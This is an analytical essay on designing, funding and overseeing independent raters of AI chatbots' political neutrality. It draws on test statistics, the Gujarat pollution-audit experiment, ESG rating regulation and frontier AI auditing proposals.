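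Someone has to decide which facts count as settled. The rater could choose facts that are awkward for each party and let referees from both sides strike out questions they consider unfair. That would make the test easier to defend, but partisans might also strike out questions about well-established facts they dislike. Vlahos and colleagues took a less rigid approach, asking their graders whether an article presented significant viewpoints in proportion and avoided exaggerating fringe ones.

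### When a lead is too small to rank

In a secret test of 400 independent pairs of requests, one model passes 95% and another 97%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times0.05}{400}+\frac{0.97\times0.03}{400}}\approx0.014$$

or 1.4 points. The 2-point lead is therefore about 1.4 standard errors, and researchers usually want about 2 before they treat a difference as real. The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from −0.7 to 4.7 points, so the model with the lower score could be the better one. The rater should publish both scores with their margins of error and not rank them.

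Ranking more models makes the problem worse. If six models all had a true pass rate of 95%, the highest score would on average be about 2.8 points above the lowest by chance alone, and a newspaper could easily report that gap as a real difference.

With about 770 independent pairs, a 2-point lead would equal 2 standard errors. Anthropic's test has 1,350 pairs, but nine pairs share each topic. If results on the same topic had a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure), the test would be about as precise as one with 520 independent pairs. Anthropic also warns that results may vary between runs by more than its reported confidence intervals, because the models write new answers each time.

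If both models are tested on the same pairs, the rater can learn more by checking which pairs each model fails. In the example, one model fails 20 and the other 12. If all 12 are among the 20, the models differ on 8 pairs, and the second model does better on every one. If the models were equally good, all 8 would favor the same model by luck about once in 128 tries. If the two sets of failures don't overlap at all, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 would happen by luck about one time in five. The same two scores can therefore be good or poor evidence of a real difference, and readers can tell which only if the rater reports the overlap.

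Each category's score in a profile needs its own margin of error. If a model passes 95% of 133 conversations with one kind of questioner, that score has a margin of nearly 4 points either way. If the rater adds categories without adding questions, each score becomes less certain.

### Secrecy against accountability

A secret test is harder to train for, but the public can't check it, and a developer can't contest a mark it thinks is wrong. Contractors could face this problem with the GSA's undisclosed tests. Even careful raters make mistakes. Eleven days after publishing its test, Anthropic corrected the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers that acknowledged opposing views from 28% (the figure in the earlier table) to 35%. Outsiders can look for other errors in that test because they have its questions and grading instructions.

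*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency* (2019) criticises policy debates for assuming that the risk of gaming justifies secrecy. A rater should have to justify each thing it hides. It has good reason to hide the exact questions, because a developer could train a model on them without making it more neutral in general. It has little reason to hide its definition of neutrality, its topics or the number of questions. Grading instructions are a harder case, because a developer needs them to contest a mark but could also train a model to satisfy them.

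A rater could also design a scoring rule that still works after everyone has seen it. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* describes a method that estimates how people will respond to a rule and accounts for this when setting it. The resulting rule led to better decisions in a real-world trial. A neutrality rater would have much less data, since there are only a few leading developers and nobody has measured how each one games a test.

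Delayed release is a practical compromise. A rater could keep 1,200 questions in three batches of 400, and every six months publish the oldest batch, with all the models' answers and marks, and write a new one. Anyone could then check the old results. To prove that it hadn't changed the questions, the rater could publish a digital fingerprint of each batch before testing. This is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The main drawback is that by the time outsiders find an error, developers may have replaced the models and customers may have made their choices.

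A trusted inspector could find errors sooner. The inspector would see the secret questions, regrade a sample of answers and report whether the published scores were sound. The public would have to trust that report until the questions were released, so having inspectors from opposing parties, each able to publish a dissent, would help.

Developers also need a way to appeal. The rater could show a developer its model's failed answers, but each answer would reveal a secret question. If a model scored 95% on 400 questions, this would reveal 20 of them, and the rater would have to retire those. They would tend to be the hardest questions, so the test would get easier unless the replacements were equally hard. Letting the inspector hear appeals in private would protect the questions, but the developer would have to argue about an answer it couldn't see.

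## Who should appoint, pay and check the raters?

Even a well-designed test depends on the people who run it, and they have less reason to be honest if the companies they rate can hire and dismiss them. The best evidence on how to solve this problem comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed the audit rules for about half of a large group of factories there and checked whether the auditors became more truthful.

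### How factories bought good reports

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered the more polluting factories to submit an audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney smoke, and report to the factory and the state regulator.

Under the system's safeguards, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories could still shop for a lenient auditor, and prices suggest that many auditors skipped some of the measurements. The average factory paid about $480 for an audit, while a proper one cost about $800 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. The regulator trusted the reports so little that its reviews of them were mostly a formality.

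### What the experiment changed

The study covered 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random to follow new rules, while 240 kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

- *Random assignment.* The researchers drew each factory's auditor by lot, and the factory had to accept the result.
- *Fixed pay from a central fund.* Auditors received about $900 per audit whatever they reported, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
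- *Back-checks.* Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- *Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.* The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned $1,050 per audit. The next quarter earned $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, so the average stayed at $900.

These reforms fit the credit rating model described earlier, in which a rater profits from lying if $F>a\,d\,V$. Fixed pay removes the fee $F$ that depends on a favourable report, and back-checks make it more likely that someone will expose a lie.

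### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Late in the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at factories under the old system, without telling the auditors. The study's estimates across all the pollutants are as follows.

| | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
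| Excess reports of compliance | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules therefore eliminated about 80% of the false reports. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors signing up.

The readings for particles in chimney smoke show how auditors cheated. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings fell between 112.5 and 150, compared with only 19% of back-checks. Most back-checks (59%) were over the limit. Auditors had apparently invented figures low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

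Factories under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network that supported the project, reports a 28% reduction. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think those readings were real.

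Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties for extreme pollution. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of the cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. An AI developer faces no comparable penalty for a slanted model unless a large customer cares, so honest neutrality ratings might have much less effect.

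The researchers tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the results might weaken over time, for instance if the back-checkers began colluding with the auditors.

### Which reform made the difference?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four reforms, because every factory in the treatment group got all of them. Testing every combination would have taken 16 groups of about 30 factories each, and the researchers judged their sample too small even to test each reform separately.

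When the bonus for accuracy began, the pollution reported by auditors under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend, while reports under the old system stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus helped, but auditors were also assigned a new set of factories at the start of that year, which might account for some of the increase.

The reforms probably also needed one another. Suppose an auditor saves $520 by not taking measurements, roughly what Duflo and colleagues estimate for travel and laboratory work, and has a 20% chance of a back-check. Cheating is a bad bet only if the auditor would lose future work worth more than

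$$\frac{520}{0.2}=2{,}600$$

dollars. Without back-checks, no amount of future work would deter the auditor, because nobody would find out. With back-checks but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. A rater of AI models that adopted only one of the reforms might therefore get very little of the benefit.

Gujarat adopted the approach more widely. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, reports that the regulator approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the choice. Factories pay a fixed price. Having factories pay their auditors is less of a problem if they can't choose the auditor or set the fee.

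India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since written random assignment into national rules on environmental audits. The rules also forbid auditors from checking their own earlier work, but leave fees to later guidelines. They are somewhat unclear, since one clause requires random assignment and another mentions audits that the project's own developer assigns. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

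### Neutrality has no pollution meter

Two competent engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar results whatever they think of environmental regulation, but two neutrality raters may disagree even when they read the same answers. The LessWrong rerun of the Post's test showed that a stricter standard can make the same answers look far more slanted. A back-check that used the stricter standard would make an honest rater who used the milder one look dishonest.

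Back-checks can still catch dishonesty and carelessness. A second team could ask the same version of the model a random 20% of the questions, several times each, and check that the rater had published real answers and followed its own grading rules. These checks would not show whether the rater had chosen a good definition of neutrality.

Paying raters for accuracy is riskier. In Gujarat the back-check stood in for the true level of pollution. A back-check of neutrality would often be just another opinion, so a bonus for matching it would reward conformity. A rater who noticed a real bias that the back-checkers missed because they shared it would lose the bonus despite being right. A bonus would be safer if it depended only on whether the rater had reported the answers correctly and applied its published rules.

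Random assignment also works best when auditors are interchangeable, and neutrality raters aren't. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in the Washington Post's test but last in Vetto's. If a lottery assigned Vetto to rate Gemini and the Post to rate GPT-5.5, the two models' scores wouldn't be comparable.

Neutrality ratings may not need a lottery, because a rater can test every leading model, whereas no auditor could have visited all 473 factories. Developers can't pick a lenient rater if every rater tests every model and publishes the results. A lottery would still be useful for choosing back-checkers or the people who grade a sample of answers.

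### How governments regulate ESG raters and eco-labels

Regulators of ESG ratings have focused on how raters behave. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), a company that sells ESG ratings in the EU generally needs authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority, which can inspect and fine it. The law has applied since 2 July 2026.

Raters must publish their methods and main assumptions. The law prefers separate environmental, social and governance ratings, and a rater that combines them must disclose how much weight it gives each. A rated company can ask to see the data behind its rating and point out factual errors, but can't influence the method or the result. AI developers could have a similar right to check that a rater recorded their models' answers correctly.

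An ESG rater can't offer consulting, credit ratings or auditing from within the same legal entity, but a sister company with the same owner can. Li, Lou and Zhang found inflated ratings under this kind of shared ownership. A similar rule for AI raters might require Forum AI to move its sales of training data into a separate company, but the two companies could keep the same investors.

The law exempts non-profit organisations that publish ratings free of charge for non-commercial purposes, as well as individual academics and journalists who do so. An equivalent law on neutrality ratings would probably exempt Chalmers University of Technology and cover Forum AI. The Washington Post would be a harder case, because it is a business but its ratings are journalism.

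The law does not require raters to agree. The European Union says that it "should not interfere with ESG rating methodologies" and describes the variety of methods as good for users and competition. Two authorised raters can therefore disagree about a company as much as before. Disclosure might help investors understand why, which is one thing Berg and colleagues asked for.

The United Kingdom plans to have its Financial Conduct Authority regulate ESG raters from June 2028. Raters there can already sign a voluntary code of conduct that draws on 2021 recommendations from the International Organization of Securities Commissions, a global body of market regulators. A voluntary code costs governments little, but raters that object to it can decline to sign.

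Eco-labels fall under separate rules. Since 27 September 2026, EU Directive 2024/825 has banned sustainability labels on consumer products unless a public authority created them or a certification scheme backs them, with an independent third party monitoring whether products meet the scheme's requirements. This should remove labels that companies award themselves. But the directive sets no common level of environmental performance, so a lenient industry label can still compete with a strict one if its certification is sound.

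### What the proposals for AI auditing offer

AI auditors with formal standards are beginning to emerge, mainly to deal with safety. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out the most detailed plan in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Miles Brundage leads AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Under this plan, auditors would verify developers' claims about safety and security, using confidential information such as training records, the inner workings of models and interviews with staff.

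The plan has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. An audit's conclusions should also lapse when the facts behind them change. This would suit neutrality ratings, which can go out of date quickly.

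Brundage and colleagues recognise that auditors can lose their independence even if their fee doesn't depend on the result, because they may fear losing the next contract or access to the next model. Philanthropists and AI companies fund most of this work today. Brundage and colleagues propose alternatives including insurers, industry levies, business customers and a fund run by a regulator. They endorse none of them, because there is little evidence about which would work, but they call for progress by the end of 2026.

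Its standards for auditors are more definite. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and people who move between auditors and AI companies should wait before auditing a former employer or client. Auditors should also avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15%, which would be difficult with so few leading AI developers. A rater with six equal clients and no other income would get about 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit.

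Eight auditing groups founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and its first standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. One founder, the Collective Intelligence Project, is also one of the three groups reviewing free expression in Anthropic's models. If that review followed the standard, the public would learn whether Anthropic was paying for it.

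### From safety to viewpoints

A neutrality rater needs much less access than a safety auditor, since anyone can ask a chatbot about voter ID laws. Special access can even do harm if it lets the developer recognise the test. But Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep or train on test questions, and a rater that uses ordinary accounts without a formal agreement gets no such promise.

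Confidential access would be most useful for checking claims that outsiders can't test. An auditor could examine a sample of ChatGPT conversations, with safeguards for users' privacy, to check OpenAI's estimate of how often its responses show political bias. It could also find out whether a developer had trained a model on a published neutrality test, or how many versions the developer had tested before announcing a score. These are factual questions, so an auditor could answer them without deciding what neutrality means.

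The definition of independence would also have to change. An auditor with no shares in Google could still have spent ten years working for a political party. Neutrality raters should disclose political work and donations along with financial ties. Expertise also plays a different role, because a specialist can judge a biological risk better than most people but has no special authority to decide whether an answer about abortion is fair to both sides.

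Some ideas for funding safety audits don't carry over to neutrality ratings. Insurers have a reason to want accurate safety audits because they pay when something goes wrong. A slanted answer rarely causes a loss that anyone could claim for, so an insurer has little reason to pay a neutrality rater.

The proposal for an "auditor of auditors" would need the most care. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body, modelled on the one that oversees US financial auditors, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would have final approval of its standards. Government approval could give the body authority over safety audits, but if the body also oversaw neutrality ratings, the party in power would approve the definition of political fairness and might be able to put unwelcome raters out of business.

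### Seven ways to organise neutrality ratings

In the table, independence means freedom from the developers whose models the rater tests. Capture is the risk that the rater comes to serve those developers or someone else. The judgements are rough because nobody has compared these arrangements for AI.

| Arrangement | Independence | Likeliest source of capture | Cost | Legitimacy | Exposure to political attack |
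|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays a rater it chose | Low | The developer | Low | Low | Low |
| Pooled fund with random assignment | High | Whoever runs the fund | Fairly high | Fairly high | Moderate |
| Subscriptions from buyers | Fairly high | The largest subscribers | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Philanthropy | High | Donors | Moderate | Depends on the donors | High |
| Public body | High | The party in power | High | High at first, then fragile | Very high |
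| Several raters with declared viewpoints | Depends on funding | Each rater's own side | High | High where they agree | Moderate |
| Panel split between parties | Fairly high | The two main parties | Moderate | Fairly high among partisans | Moderate |

Having the developer pay the rater is the easiest arrangement to set up and the closest to the system that failed in Gujarat. A fixed fee and a promise to publish every result would help, but the developer could still hire a different rater the next year.

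Developers could pay into a pooled fund that they don't control, as Gujarat's factories now pay a fixed price for an auditor they can't choose. To use invented costs, suppose three raters each test one model from each of eight developers at $200,000 per model, and back-checks add 20%. The total is $5.76 million a year, or $720,000 per developer, which the leading developers could easily afford. Gujarat could require its factories to submit audits, but a voluntary fund couldn't force developers to take part. It would have to make them commit several years' money in advance, or a developer could leave after its first bad score.

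A rater could sell subscriptions to businesses that build products on AI models, which have a reason to want accurate ratings. If it had many small subscribers, it could offend any one developer without risking much of its income. But the public might not be able to read the ratings. A rater can also be attacked through its subscribers, as NewsGuard was when the Federal Trade Commission restricted large advertising groups' use of its scores.

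A philanthropic foundation can pay for free public ratings and for research that has no paying customer. The main weaknesses are that grants end and that critics will judge the rater by its donors' politics. Grants from foundations on the left and the right would be a better defence than one large grant, provided no donor could veto a result.

If the rater were a public body, the government could give it steady funding and hire skilled people. Brundage and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for safety risks, has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. But a neutrality rater would have to grade what chatbots say about the government itself. Officials who owe their jobs to a president would decide whether answers about that president were fair. A long fixed term for the rater's director would reduce this conflict of interest but not remove it.

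The last two arrangements in the table specify who judges the answers but not who pays, so a pooled fund or a foundation could pay for either.

A conservative, a progressive and a libertarian rater could each declare their viewpoint, test every model and publish their own results. If a government attacked one rater, the other two could continue. If all three found the same model slanted on immigration, the finding would be hard to dismiss as partisan. When they disagreed, developers would quote the most favourable rater, and many readers would trust only the rater on their own side. The fund should therefore require each developer that advertises one score to publish all three.

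A panel split evenly between Democrats and Republicans would be harder for either party to dismiss, but it could deadlock. The US Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, has six seats, with at most three for any one party, and needs four votes to act. A neutrality panel could avoid some deadlocks by publishing each side's scores instead of voting on a single score. It would still leave out independents, and it would make little sense in Sweden, where eight parties sit in parliament.

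A pooled fund that pays several raters with declared viewpoints looks like the best combination for rating neutrality. Developers couldn't choose their rater, and no single group would define fairness. Someone would still have to appoint the fund's trustees and decide which viewpoints deserved a rater. Those choices would attract the same lobbying as the definition of neutrality, so the fund would need to settle them in public before its raters assessed any models.
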